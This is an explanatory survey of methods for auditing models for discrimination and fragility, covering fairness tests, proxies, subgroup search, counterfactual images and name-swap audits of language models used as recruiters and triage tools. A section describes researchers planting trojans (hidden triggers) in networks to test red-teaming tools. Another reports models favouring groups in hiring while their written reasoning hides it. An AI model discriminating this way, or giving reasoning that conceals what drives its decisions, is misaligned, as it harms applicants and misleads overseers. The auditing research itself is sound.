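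Some audits address both problems by attacking the model with altered versions of a random sample of people. They measure the alterations with a "fair distance", which ignores changes to protected attributes and counts changes to relevant features. Xue, Yurochkin and Sun developed such a test in *Auditing ML Models for Individual Bias and Unfairness* (2020), as did Maity, Xue and colleagues in *Statistical Inference for Individual Fairness* (2021). Both tests measure how much worse a model performs when the auditor replaces people with similar ones, and both allow for sampling error.

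In a simplified example, an auditor draws 400 correctly approved applicants at random, and the attack may change each person's sex and move their income by up to £100. If 60 of them lose their approval, the rate is 15%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 11.5% to 18.5%. The model fails if the auditor had decided beforehand to tolerate at most 10%. A stronger attack could only raise the rate, so the model still fails even if the search was poor. A low rate wouldn't show that the model is acceptable, because a stronger attack might find more reversals.

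The auditor should then repeat the attack while holding sex fixed. If 55 of the 60 people still lose their loans when only their income changes, by £100, the model is mainly fragile, and sex matters in only five of the cases.

The guarantee holds only for the chosen distance. If one group has more debt than another and the auditor therefore chooses a distance that ignores debt, the test will count any use of debt as discrimination, even though debt affects whether people can repay. If the distance gives a large weight to differences in postcode, the test may miss discrimination by area.

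### Proxies

A proxy is a feature that reveals a protected attribute. Udeshi and colleagues give the example of a city where certain ethnic groups live in certain areas. A lender's model that uses location can then treat those groups differently without using ethnicity.

Suppose the lender's model subtracts 2 points for applicants from northern postcodes, where 80% of group B and 10% of group A live. The model doesn't use ethnicity, so changing an applicant's ethnicity never alters a decision and the search finds no discriminatory pairs. Yet the postcode penalty lowers group B's scores by an average of 1.6 points and group A's by 0.2. The difference of 1.4 points is equivalent to a boundary distance of 0.28.

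To find proxies, an auditor can train a second model to predict the protected attribute from the features the lender uses. If the two groups are equally large, 89% of northern applicants belong to group B, so postcode is a strong predictor of group. The auditor can then hold the postcode fixed and then let it change, as with a protected attribute, to see how much it affects each applicant.

Average correlations are a poor way to look for proxies because they can hide a strong one. Xiao and colleagues conclude that the protected attributes in their datasets are not significantly correlated with any other feature, and cite an average correlation of 0.09 for Adult. But the average would also be about 0.09 if one feature had a correlation of 0.8 with sex and eleven others had 0.03. Adult contains a strong proxy for sex, since its relationship feature includes the values "husband" and "wife".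 Several weak proxies can also combine to reveal the protected attribute, which is another reason to train a model on all the features.

Finding a proxy doesn't settle whether the lender may use it. The auditor can check whether postcode still helps predict repayment among people of the same ethnicity. If it doesn't, the model is probably using postcode as a stand-in for ethnicity. If it does, postcode adds information beyond ethnicity, and someone with legal authority has to decide whether that justifies the harm to group B.

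### Searching combinations of attributes

Checking one attribute at a time can hide unequal treatment of subgroups. Suppose a lender has equal numbers of applicants in four subgroups, all equally creditworthy, and approves them at these rates:

| | Under 40 | 40 and over | All ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 30% | 70% | 50% |
| Men | 70% | 30% | 50% |
| Everyone | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Comparing women with men shows no difference, and neither does comparing younger with older applicants. Checking every combination of attributes soon becomes impractical. For each of ten yes-or-no attributes, a subgroup's definition can require "yes", require "no" or ignore the attribute, which gives 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possibilities.

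In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (2018), Kearns, Neel and colleagues treat the auditor as an adversary who searches combinations of attributes for the worst-treated subgroup. They multiply each subgroup's gap by its share of the population, because otherwise the search would tend to pick out very small groups with bad results by chance. If women under 40 make up 25% of applicants and their approval rate is 20 points below average, they score 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.05. A subgroup with 1% of applicants and a gap of 50 points scores only 0.005. Because this weighting could hide a small group that the model treats very badly, the auditor should also list the largest unweighted gaps among subgroups above some minimum size.

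The auditor can avoid trying every combination by training a second model to predict refusals from the attributes, then examining the people with the highest predicted chance of refusal. This finds only the patterns that the second model can represent. A model that adds one effect for sex to another for age would find nothing in the table, because both effects are zero on average. After the auditor finds a subgroup, the developer can retrain the lender's model to treat that subgroup better, and the auditor searches again.

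The subgroups can also differ in recourse. *Fairness Aware Counterfactuals for Subgroups* (Kavouras et al., 2023) compares how well the same change works for different protected groups within a subgroup. Among refused self-employed people under 40, for example, cutting debt by one unit might win approval for 60% of the men but only 25% of the women. Unlike burden, this comparison doesn't need a single distance that combines every kind of change, because everyone makes the same change. It also gives the auditor a concrete case to investigate.

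### Guarding against false discoveries

An auditor who tests enough subgroups will find apparent discrimination even in a model that treats them all alike. Suppose the lender wrongly refuses 20% of qualified applicants in every subgroup, and an auditor examines 200 subgroups of 50 qualified people each. Each test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm, so the auditor can expect about 200 × 0.05 = 10 of them. If the tests are independent, the chance of getting none is about 1 in 28,000.

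With only 50 people per subgroup, the worst of the 200 subgroups will typically have a wrongful refusal rate of about 36% by chance. An auditor who reported only that subgroup would seem to have strong evidence of discrimination.

The auditor can guard against this by setting aside a held-out sample before the search. Suppose it contains another 50 qualified people from each subgroup. The auditor retests only the 10 suspicious subgroups, and since chance produced their high rates, the new rates should be around 20% again. At the 5% level, the 10 retests would still produce half a false alarm on average. The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of retests, which gives 0.5% for each test and keeps the chance of any false alarm to about 5%. A subgroup with a true rate of 50% would almost certainly stand out in both samples.

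Splitting the data makes it harder to detect subgroups the model treats worse. If the auditor had listed the 200 subgroups in advance, it would be better to test each one on all 100 of its people, at a level of 0.05/200 = 0.025%. This would detect a subgroup with a true rate of 40% about 86% of the time, compared with about two-thirds of the time for the two-stage method. The held-out sample is most useful when the search builds its subgroups from the data, because nobody then knows how many it has effectively tested.

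The auditor can use the held-out sample only once. If the retest fails and the auditor looks for other subgroups, confirming those requires new data. The two samples must also contain different people, because a second record of the same person is not independent evidence.

### Hidden subgroups in chest X-rays

Auditors of image classifiers often have few attributes to combine. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, looked for failing groups without using group labels. They used 223,228 chest X-rays and a model that detects an enlarged heart:

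1. They trained the model on 178,684 images.
2. On another 22,263 images, they combined the model's predictions with a description of each image from CLIP, a general-purpose network trained on pictures and text. They then sorted the images into 15 clusters.
3. They assigned the remaining 22,281 images to these clusters and measured the model's performance in each.
4. They compared each cluster with all the other images and applied a Bonferroni correction.

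Each cluster had four measures of performance, which made 60 comparisons in all. Without a correction for multiple comparisons, about three would have been false alarms. The table compares the clusters with 17 groups based on recorded information such as sex, age, race and camera angle. Sensitivity is the share of enlarged hearts that the model detects.

| | 15 discovered clusters | 17 recorded groups |
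|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.61–0.92 | 0.80–0.94 |
| Sensitivity | 0.10–0.98 | 0.39–0.60 |
| Groups whose accuracy differed significantly | 11 | 8 |

Bissoto and colleagues conclude that the clusters reveal larger gaps than the recorded groups do. However, much of the difference in accuracy comes from a single cluster, where the model labelled 98% of both enlarged and normal hearts as enlarged. About 61% of the hearts in that cluster were enlarged, so its accuracy was 0.61. The method uses the model's predictions to form the clusters, so this one may mostly group positive predictions rather than a particular kind of patient. Accuracy in the other clusters ranges from 0.76 to 0.92, which is hardly wider than the range for the recorded groups.

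Other clusters had features that doctors could investigate. One contained many men with a high body mass index, and the model detected only 10% of their enlarged hearts. The margin of error was 10 percentage points, which suggests that the cluster included only about 35 patients with the condition. The model also performed poorly on a cluster containing many images with pacemakers. Bissoto and colleagues retrained the model to do better on that cluster, and its balanced accuracy on pacemaker images rose from 70.0% to 73.2%. They tested this on only 200 labelled images, so the improvement could be due to chance.

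To test the method against a known answer, they also added artificial lines and hospital tags to the X-rays, more often to those showing enlarged hearts. The clusters separated all four combinations of the two marks. On real images, the clusters depended on which network was used to describe the images. Replacing CLIP with a network trained on biomedical data increased the number of clusters associated with lung disease from zero to four.

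Examining clusters can't replace comparing protected groups. Among the recorded groups, Black patients had the largest disparity. Among patients without an enlarged heart, the model wrongly reported one for 11% of Black patients, compared with 6% of patients overall. None of the CLIP clusters had a significant association with being Black, so an auditor who examined only the clusters would have missed the disparity.

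## Auditing image and language models

The smallest change that alters an image classifier's decision usually looks like static. Tiny changes to many pixels add up, so an attack can spread the change too thinly for anyone to see. The attack brightens or darkens each pixel, whichever raises the new class's score, and in an ordinary network these choices form no pattern that a person would recognise.

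Such a change can still be used to measure fragility. In *Adversarial Fragility and Language Vulnerability in Clinical AI*, Gabriel and Yusuf (2026) attacked a network that sorts chest X-rays into COVID-19, non-COVID pneumonia and normal. Changing each pixel by at most 2.1% of the full range reduced the network's accuracy on 150 images from 89.3% to 62.0%, and it labelled 24 of the 50 healthy patients as having non-COVID pneumonia. But a doctor could not tell from the altered images what the network treats as a sign of pneumonia.

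JPEG compression doesn't choose the most damaging direction for each pixel, as the attack does, and random changes of the same size usually do far less harm. Gabriel and Yusuf's suggestion that compression and differences between scanners may already cause such failures therefore needs more support than the fact that they alter pixels by similar amounts. An auditor would have to test real compressed images. The attack missed some errors, since accuracy was slightly higher (64.0%) with a budget of 4.3% than with the smaller budget.

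### Making the change recognisable

Searching a generative model's latent codes instead of pixels can produce changes that people can name. A small step in the code might make a face older or its hair longer, and the generator adjusts all the pixels to match.

Another is to let the classifier guide a diffusion model, which learns to turn noise into realistic images by removing a little noise at a time. Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues (2025), in *Development and validation of an AI algorithm*, did this with photographs of the retina. They add noise to a photograph until it is halfway to pure noise, then remove the noise again in small steps. In simplified form, each step is

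new image = denoised image + a·(slope of the classifier's score) − b·(slope of the distance from the original)

The diffusion model keeps the image realistic, the classifier pushes it towards "diseased" or "healthy", and the last term keeps it close to the original photograph. The numbers a and b set the strength of each push. One image takes a little over a minute to generate.

An ordinary classifier's slope is mostly noise, so it guides the diffusion model poorly. Ilanchezian and colleagues therefore add a second classifier that has gone through adversarial training. Its slopes look more like real signs of disease, but it is less accurate. As a compromise, they turn from the ordinary classifier's slope toward the second one's, up to a fixed angle. If the two slopes point 70° apart and the limit is 30°, the search turns 30° toward the second slope. Experts couldn't tell the resulting retinal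 photographs from real ones, but they could often spot generated images of another type of eye scan.

The remaining option is to explain an adversarially trained classifier directly. Scattered changes to single pixels no longer fool such a model, so it has to rely on larger patterns. For the bachelor's thesis *Are Neural Networks Robust to Gradient-Based Adversaries Also More Explainable?*, Senthilkumar (2024) trained one ordinary digit classifier and three on attacks of increasing strength. The stronger the attack in training, the closer the counterfactuals were to real digits of the new class. On a table of house prices, the adversarially trained models had a clear advantage only near the decision boundary. The search prioritized resemblance to the new class over closeness to the original, so the counterfactuals do not show the smallest possible changes.

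Each method makes the change easier to recognise by adding something that does not come from the audited model:

| Method | What comes from elsewhere |
|---|---|
| Search in a generative model | The generator, its training images and any labels for features such as hair |
| Guided diffusion | The diffusion model, its training images and often a second classifier |
| Adversarially trained classifier | The whole classifier, unless it is the one in use |

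A realistic lesion may therefore appear in a retinal counterfactual because the diffusion model has learned what diseased eyes look like. The auditor can check whether the audited classifier uses the lesion by removing only that lesion and running the classifier again.

### Changing faces to test a smile detector

Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues (2019), in *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias*, trained a network to detect smiles in photographs of celebrities, then tested whether features such as make-up, age and facial hair affected its answers:

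1. They trained a generator that turns a code of 128 numbers into a face, and an encoder that turns a face back into a code.
2. For each feature, such as heavy make-up, they collected the codes of 800 faces with it and 800 without it, and trained a linear classifier to separate them. The direction at right angles to its boundary adds or removes the feature.
3. They moved random codes along this direction, generated the faces and ran the smile detector on them.

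Their main measure is

sensitivity = E[f(G(z + d)) − f(G(z))]

where z is a code, d is the direction for the feature, G is the generator and f is the smile score. Changes in opposite directions cancel out in this average. If adding make-up turns 10 of 100 faces from "not smiling" to "smiling" and 8 the other way, the net change in decisions is only 2%, although 18% of them changed. Denton and colleagues therefore also counted the two kinds of change separately.

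The detector responded to several features that should not matter, even when the mouths looked almost the same. On real photographs, it wrongly detected a smile in 19.0% of unsmiling faces with heavy make-up, compared with 12.3% of those without. These error rates alone can't show that make-up caused the difference, because people who wear heavy make-up also differ from others in age, sex and hairstyle. Comparing altered versions of the same face is meant to rule out such differences.

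Denton and colleagues chose not to apply the method to the dataset's "male" label. Moving along the direction for that label would change many features that celebrities of one sex tend to share, so the result would be weak evidence about gender itself. They recommend changing only features that people can see, such as a beard.

### When the generator is at fault

Even the direction for make-up sometimes changed the hair or removed a beard, because these features go together in the training photographs. If a generator also widened the smile slightly whenever it added make-up, a detector that uses only the mouth would give a higher score, and the auditor would wrongly conclude that it relies on make-up.

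Denton and colleagues reduced this risk by using equal shares of smiling faces with and without each feature. They also inspected the images, but left a larger test with human raters for later. An auditor can add three checks. Encoding and regenerating photographs without any edit shows how many decisions change because the generator copies faces imperfectly. Moving the codes equally far in random directions shows how many decisions change after any edit of that size. People who don't know what the auditor is testing can also say whether anything else in the picture looks different.

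In *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021) used a generator to make recognisable features that fooled an image classifier. These features suggested which false associations the classifier had learned. The researchers then tested each suspected association by pasting one natural image into another to see whether it caused the predicted error. This is the most convincing check because it uses no generated images, so if the error occurs, it can't come from a fault in the generator.

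### Reading skin images with dermatologists

Identifying what changed in a medical image may require a specialist. *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, 2023) examined five classifiers that help detect skin cancer, including two smartphone apps. For each photograph, a generator made one version that the classifier rated benign and one that it rated malignant. Any fault that the generator adds to every image, such as a slight blur, should appear in both versions, so comparing them guards against mistaking the fault for something the classifier uses.

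Two dermatologists separately examined thousands of these images without knowing which version was which. They noted every difference and chose the version that looked more like melanoma. Darker pigmentation was the most common difference for every classifier. It usually made the classifiers more likely to predict melanoma, as it does dermatologists. The exception was ModelDerm on close-up images from a dermatoscope, a type of image not in its training data.

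The classifiers also responded to the texture of the surrounding skin and the colour balance of the photograph. Colour balance depends partly on the camera and the lighting, so the same mole could get a different result in different lighting. None of the five classifiers performed well on the only image collection that did not overlap with any of their training data.

How often a feature changes is only a rough guide to its influence. DeGrave and colleagues point out that the frequency also depends on how many images the feature applies to, what the generator tends to alter and what dermatologists can see. They also excluded images with visible defects and those that failed to produce the intended decision. An auditor should report these exclusions by skin tone, because patients with dark skin would be underrepresented in the audit if the generator failed more often on their photographs.

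### Finding the concepts behind a subjective label

Some labels are a matter of opinion, such as whether a photograph is private. Baia and Cavallaro (2025), in *Cross-modal Counterfactual Explanations*, describe DeX, a method that explains these decisions in words and never generates an image. One model describes the photograph, and a second reduces the description to tags such as "woman" or "license". DeX then takes the list of numbers that represents the photograph, x, and subtracts a direction e that stands for up to three of the tags:

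x′ = x − e

If the classifier's answer changes from "private" to "public", those tags become a possible explanation. DeX found at least one explanation for 99.4% of the correctly classified private photographs in the PrivacyAlert dataset and 92% in VISPR. The explanations showed that different kinds of photographs count as private in the two datasets. Private photographs in PrivacyAlert mostly involve nudity or intimate moments, while those in VISPR also include documents, phones and cars with visible number plates. A classifier trained only on PrivacyAlert might therefore label a picture of a passport as public.

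Baia and Cavallaro also tried 200 random changes per photograph, which is a reasonable comparison because ten tags give 10 + 45 + 120 = 175 combinations of up to three. At least one random change altered the decision for 22% of photographs in PrivacyAlert and 46% in VISPR. These figures fell to 3% and 26% when only decisions made with at least 70% confidence were counted. So on VISPR, even a confident change of decision is fairly weak evidence that the tag mattered.

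The classifier in these tests was linear, which limits what DeX could discover. With weights w, the new score is f(x) − w·e, so removing "woman" lowers the score by the same amount in every photograph, regardless of what else is in it. The explanations also depend on the two models that supply the tags. For a picture of six people around a table, these models tagged the chairs, cups and backpacks but not the people, so DeX could not report that the people mattered.

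### Planting a fault on purpose

Nobody has a complete list of a real model's faults, so researchers plant known faults to measure how many an audit misses. One such fault is a trojan, a hidden rule that links a trigger to a wrong answer, such as "call any picture with a green star in it a goldfish". In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 trojans of three types and tested whether various tools helped people discover the triggers.

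Sixteen of the tools highlight the parts of an existing image that influenced the decision, and the trojans proved difficult for them. These tools can explain only the images they receive, so they can't reveal the rule if none of those images contains a green star. Casper and colleagues also tested seven methods that create new images from what the network responds to, which could in principle produce a green star even if the auditor had never thought of one. More recently, in 2026, Bissoto and colleagues planted faults by adding lines and hospital tags to X-rays.

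Testing a method on a dozen planted faults can give only a rough estimate of its success rate. If it finds 9 of 12, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 43% to 95%. The auditor should also run the method on a copy of the model without any planted fault, to see how often it raises a false alarm. To test a discrimination audit, a developer could train several copies of a skin classifier to underrate melanoma on dark skin by different amounts. The smallest amount the audit detects shows how large a real bias it could miss.

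### Changing a name in a prompt

Auditors test a language model by changing a name, a word or a sentence in its prompt. A counterfactual prompt differs from the original only in a cue to the person's group, and the auditor compares the model's answers to the two prompts.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, used such prompts to test 14 models as recruiters. They wrote 24,024 pairs of applications that were identical except that one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. Each model answered "yes" or "no" to whether it would invite each applicant to a phone interview. GPT-3.5-turbo accepted only the White applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black applicant in 443, which gives a gap of (953 − 443)/24,024 = 2.12 percentage points. The table shows the gaps for nine of the models. A negative gap favours Black names.

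| Model | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.61 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −3.01 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | −0.37 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.70 |
| Grok-4.1-fast | −0.40 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | −1.04 |
| GLM-5.1 | −1.60 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 |

The gap for GPT-5.4-mini could easily be due to chance, and those for Gemini and Grok are not significant after correcting for the 14 models tested. Ten of the twelve later models with results for gender favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations of models, but their only model from 2023 is GPT-3.5-turbo.

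A cue meant to signal group membership may also convey other information. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés and had GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek, Llama and Mistral models estimate a salary for each version. The estimates for the men's versions were 0.98% to 2.82% higher on average. However, the men's résumés used words such as "decisive", while the women's used words such as "empathetic". In a follow-up on 300 résumés with four of the models, they varied this wording separately from the name, title and pronouns. The "male" wording raised the estimate in all eight tests. The male name, title and pronouns raised it in only four, where they accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the gap.

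*Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) describes an earlier audit in which Omar and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions with different patient details. The models' recommendations differed by the patient's race, income, housing and sexual or gender identity without medical justification.

Bias can also enter before anyone makes a decision. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) examines nearly a million language-model summaries of 1,073 résumés. Changing the name on a résumé mainly affected the assessment of the candidate in the summary, and had less effect on the facts included. If a recruiter reads only the summary, an auditor who tests decisions based on full résumés will miss this bias.

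### Separating bias from unstable answers

Language models can give different answers to the same prompt, so a different answer after a name change doesn't prove that the name mattered. In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) had five models judge how urgently emergency patients needed care, using 9,346 pairs of cases that differed only in the patient's gender and first name. GPT-4.1-Nano assigned different levels of urgency to the two versions in 9.9% of pairs, and Nemotron-3-Super did so in 43.8%. Gemini-3-Flash did so in 11.7% of pairs, but repeating a prompt changed its answer only 0.4% of the time.

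A high rate of changed answers can come from fragility with little discrimination. Let r be the number of pairs in which the woman was rated less urgent, divided by the number in which the man was. The net disadvantage for women is then

net gap = share of changed pairs × (r − 1)/(r + 1)

For Gemini, r was 1.34, which gives 11.7 × 0.34/2.34 = 1.7 percentage points against women. For Nemotron, r was 0.92, which gives 1.8 points against men. Nemotron changed almost four times as many answers, yet its net gap was about the same size. An auditor could measure how much of Nemotron's instability is related to gender by replacing each name with another of the same gender and recounting the changed answers.

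Hiding the patient's name, age and gender cut Gemini's rate of changed answers to 0.5%. For DeepSeek-V3.1, r fell from 2.15 to 1.00, but only to 1.25 when the prompt still gave the patient's age. Young and Matthews conclude that age accounted for most of the remaining bias. This is puzzling because both versions of a patient have the same age. If nothing else in the prompts differed, r could deviate from 1 only by chance.

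A later audit by the same researchers found no clear bias in a different medical task. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) tested 17 models in 24 configurations, including GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and models from the Llama, DeepSeek and Qwen families. They stated the patient's race and sex directly or signaled them through a name. In their own cases, they used at least two names per group so that the effect of one unusual name wouldn't be mistaken for a group effect. They also used the same random seed for both patients in a comparison to limit differences due to chance.

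None of the 1,386 comparisons remained significant after correction for multiple testing. Pain ratings for different groups were equivalent to within one point on a 0-to-10 scale. The evidence on opioids is weaker because a smaller study of four models in the same paper could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points. The choice of model and settings mattered far more than the patient's group. The same White male patient received the higher opioid dose in 6% of answers from one configuration and 93% from another.

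### Rewording the prompt

An auditor can also look for adversarial text, a rewording that keeps the meaning but changes the model's answer. Gabriel and Yusuf wrote 20 patient descriptions in standard English, Nigerian Pidgin and Yoruba-inflected English. They then asked Llama 3.1 8B and the Nigerian model N-ATLAS for a diagnosis.

| | Standard English | Nigerian Pidgin | Yoruba-inflected English |
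|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, correct | 80% | 65% | 60% |
| N-ATLAS, correct | 85% | 55% | 75% |

N-ATLAS changed its diagnosis for 10 of the 20 patients when the description was in Pidgin, so its answers clearly depended on the wording. Whether Pidgin makes it less accurate is less certain. Its correct answers fell from 17 to 11, but a paired test gives a p-value of at least 0.07 for every possible combination of gains and losses behind that drop. Testing hundreds of cases would settle the question, which matters because a model that is fragile to this wording would also treat Pidgin speakers unequally.

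The more rewordings an auditor tries, the more likely the model is to change its answer by chance. If a model changes its answer at random 2% of the time, the chance of at least one change in 50 attempts is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%. Before reporting a fault, the auditor should run both the original and the rewording that changed the answer several more times.

### Realistic prompts can bring bias back

Most of these tests use short, artificial prompts. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, show that a model can pass such a test and still discriminate under more realistic conditions. They had models screen real résumés from the technology sector under different names, always with an instruction not to discriminate. With a simple prompt, the gaps in interview rates were close to zero, but gaps appeared when they added a company's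 name, location and description of its culture from its public careers page.

When given details from Meta's careers page, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash all favoured Black applicants by 6 to 9 percentage points. The gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points. Whenever bias appeared, it favoured Black over White applicants and women over men. Removing the page's diversity language made little difference, so that language was not the cause.

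Small changes to the task could hide the bias again. When the three larger models had to explain their reasoning before answering, the gap disappeared, but it returned when they were told to accept only the top 10% of candidates. For that test, Karvonen and Marks used Claude 3.5 Sonnet because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected almost everyone, which left hardly any gap to measure.

Reading the models' explanations did not reveal the bias. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the applicant's apparent race or gender, and its written reasoning never mentioned either. Removing names isn't enough to prevent bias, since some models also favoured applicants who belonged to the alumni network of a historically Black college. An auditor should therefore test the employer's exact prompt with complete résumés, and repeat the test whenever the prompt or model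 changes.

With access to a model's internal values, an auditor can also test whether it is using information about race. Karvonen and Marks averaged these values over prompts about Black people and over prompts about White people. The difference between the averages gives a direction u that represents race. They then changed the internal values v at every step to

v′ = v − (v·u − b)·u

where b is the midpoint between the two groups. If one group averages 3 along this direction and the other averages 1, every applicant gets a 2. The edit reduced the gaps in all the open models they tested to below 2.5 points, and usually below 1. It also reduced the gap between colleges, although the direction came from a separate set of prompts that had nothing to do with colleges. This is good evidence that the models were inferring race from the college and using it.

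## Checking whether the explanation can be trusted

A counterfactual explanation can be correct and still mislead. The change it describes may be one of several that are equally small, a nearly identical applicant may receive different advice, and the advice may stop working once the lender retrains its model. An auditor therefore has to repeat the search for counterfactuals under slightly different conditions before drawing conclusions about the model.

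### Equally small changes

Suppose a lender approves anyone with an income of at least 1 or a debt of at most 0, in standardised units. An applicant with an income of 0 and a debt of 1 can get a loan by raising her income by 1 or by cutting her debt by 1, and no smaller change would get her approved. Virgolin and Fracaros (2022) note in *On the Robustness of Sparse Counterfactual Explanations to Adverse Perturbations* that the nearest counterfactual need not be unique. If the software returns only the change in income, an auditor may conclude that debt doesn't matter.

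Wachter and colleagues thought several different counterfactuals would often be more informative than the closest one. Comparing methods can also reveal alternative counterfactuals. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) notes that even very similar methods produce significantly different counterfactuals, and that there are no clear guidelines for judging them beyond checking that the decision changes.

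### Different advice for similar people

Under the same rule, an applicant at (0.01, 1) is slightly closer to approval through income, and one at (0, 0.99) is slightly closer through debt. A search for the smallest change therefore gives these almost identical applicants different advice. *CONFEX* (2025) measures such jumps by dividing the distance between the two counterfactuals by the size of the change needed to reach the first. Here the counterfactuals are 1.41 apart and reaching the first takes a change of 0.99, so the result is 1.43.

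Two similar applicants may be advised to make very different changes, but the sizes of the smallest changes they need can't differ by more than the distance between them. If one applicant needs a change of 1, a neighbour 0.1 away could move to her position and then make the same change, for a total of at most 1.1. If the search reports 1.8 for the neighbour, it has missed a change at least 0.7 shorter. This check works for ordinary distances as long as both people may make the same changes. If age is fixed, two applicants of different ages may need changes of very different sizes even if the search is correct.

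Artelt, Vaquet and colleagues (2021) argue in *Evaluating Robustness of Counterfactual Explanations* that unstable explanations are unfair to individuals. In their example, two applicants have similar finances, but one is told to get a small pay rise and the other is told to get a large one and make other changes too. If both are allowed to make the same changes, the likely cause is a poor search for explanations, and the auditor should rule that out before attributing the difference to the model.

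### Choosing plausible counterfactuals

Artelt and colleagues propose replacing the closest counterfactual with a plausible one, which must also lie where records with the desired outcome are common. To compare the two, they added random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to every feature of a record, searched for the counterfactual again, and measured how far it had moved. The table shows the range of median distances for three kinds of model. The size of the noise is calculated from the number of features, and all distances are sums of absolute changes.

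| Dataset | Average size of the noise | Movement, closest | Movement, plausible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wine, 13 features | 10.4 | 9.3–10.2 | 1.7–2.4 |
| Breast cancer, 30 features | 23.9 | 23.3–24.1 | 21.4–23.1 |
| Handwritten digits, 64 features | 51.1 | 53.7–57.7 | 48.8–49.5 |

The plausible counterfactuals moved less than the closest ones in every test, but the difference was large only for wine. The closest ones moved about as far as the records themselves, which doesn't suggest instability. Artelt and colleagues also prove that for a linear model with d features, this noise moves the closest counterfactual by an average squared distance of d − 1. They call this growth with d a "curse of dimensionality", but the noise moves the original record slightly more, by an average squared distance of d.

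An explainer, the software that produces the explanations, can also easily be made stable in a way that requires applicants to change more than necessary. It would be perfectly stable if it gave everyone the same typical customer as a target. If that customer were at (1.5, −0.5) in the loan model, the refused applicant at (0, 1) would have to move 2.12 units when 1 would be enough. Artelt and colleagues don't report how much further their plausible counterfactuals were from the original records, so their results can't show whether the extra stability was worth the extra distance.

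### When circumstances change

*The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) warns that advice on how to get a different decision relies on a model that is stable over time and never penalises someone for improving further. In *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) describe a 32-year-old loan applicant with $4,000 in her account. The bank tells her that she would get the loan with $14,000, so she plans to save for two years. She is assuming that turning 34 won't matter and that having more than $14,000 would also be enough.

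A complex model can violate these assumptions, and the applicant can't tell from the explanation whether it does. Günther and colleagues prove that a counterfactual gives no reliable information about the model's behaviour if neither it nor the original input has a stable region around it. A region around the counterfactual is stable if the model approves every record in it, and a region around the input is stable if the model refuses every record in it but would approve each one after the same change.

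They propose that the provider issue an "explanation card" with each counterfactual, stating when the advice holds. In one example, which uses a decision tree trained on German credit data, the card advises an applicant to save 100 marks. It adds that this will work as long as her savings stay above that amount and she doesn't open a checking account. Changing her housing won't affect the advice, but a new job might. An auditor can test such a card by checking whether the model approves random records from the region the card describes.

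Setbacks can also increase how much a person has to change. Suppose the applicant at (0, 1) raises her income by 1.67 as advised, but her debt grows by 0.25 in the meantime. Her score is now −1, so she needs another 0.33 units of income. Virgolin and Fracaros added realistic setbacks to five datasets and found that people often needed to do much more than the original advice suggested, and that some could no longer get approval at all. When the search allowed for setbacks in advance, recovering from them took much less effort. Setbacks were easier to allow for in the features a person was trying to change than in the ones meant to stay the same.

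### After the lender retrains

A counterfactual just past the decision boundary has no margin for a change in the model. If the lender raises the minimum score from 0 to 0.3, it will refuse the applicant who made exactly the recommended change of (+0.6, −0.8). If she had gone 10% further, she would have scored 0.5 and received the loan.

Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026) measure this problem in *Robust to Which Model Change?* They generated counterfactuals for neural networks on four datasets, then tested them on 200 altered versions of each network. Some versions had different random starting weights, while others used resampled data, a different design or slightly changed weights. The table shows results for home equity loans. Distance is the average change per feature, in units of the feature's median absolute deviation.

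| Method | What it looks for | Still valid | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter | A small change | 52% | 0.44 |
| Nearest neighbour | A similar record with the desired outcome | 83% | 0.86 |
| APΔS | A result that survives small changes to the weights | 95% | 0.36 |
| BetaRCE | A result that survives on a sample of retrained models | 98% | 0.92 |
| RobX, balanced | A stable region around the result | 100% | 0.96 |
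| RobX, strict | A more stable region | 100% | 1.37 |

Across the four datasets, changing the random starting weights altered only 4.6% of the networks' predictions on average. Ordinary records mostly lie well away from the decision boundary, so they stay on the same side when it shifts slightly. Wachter's method stops near the boundary, which is about equally likely to shift in either direction, and its 52% is close to the 50% expected by chance.

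More durable advice usually required larger changes, but APΔS gave more durable advice than Wachter's method while requiring smaller changes. Wachter's search therefore wasn't finding the smallest changes by this distance. APΔS didn't do as well on every dataset. On breast cancer data, 94% of its counterfactuals survived small changes to the model's weights, but only 11% survived retraining from a new random start. Counterfactuals guaranteed to survive one kind of change to the model may therefore fail under another.

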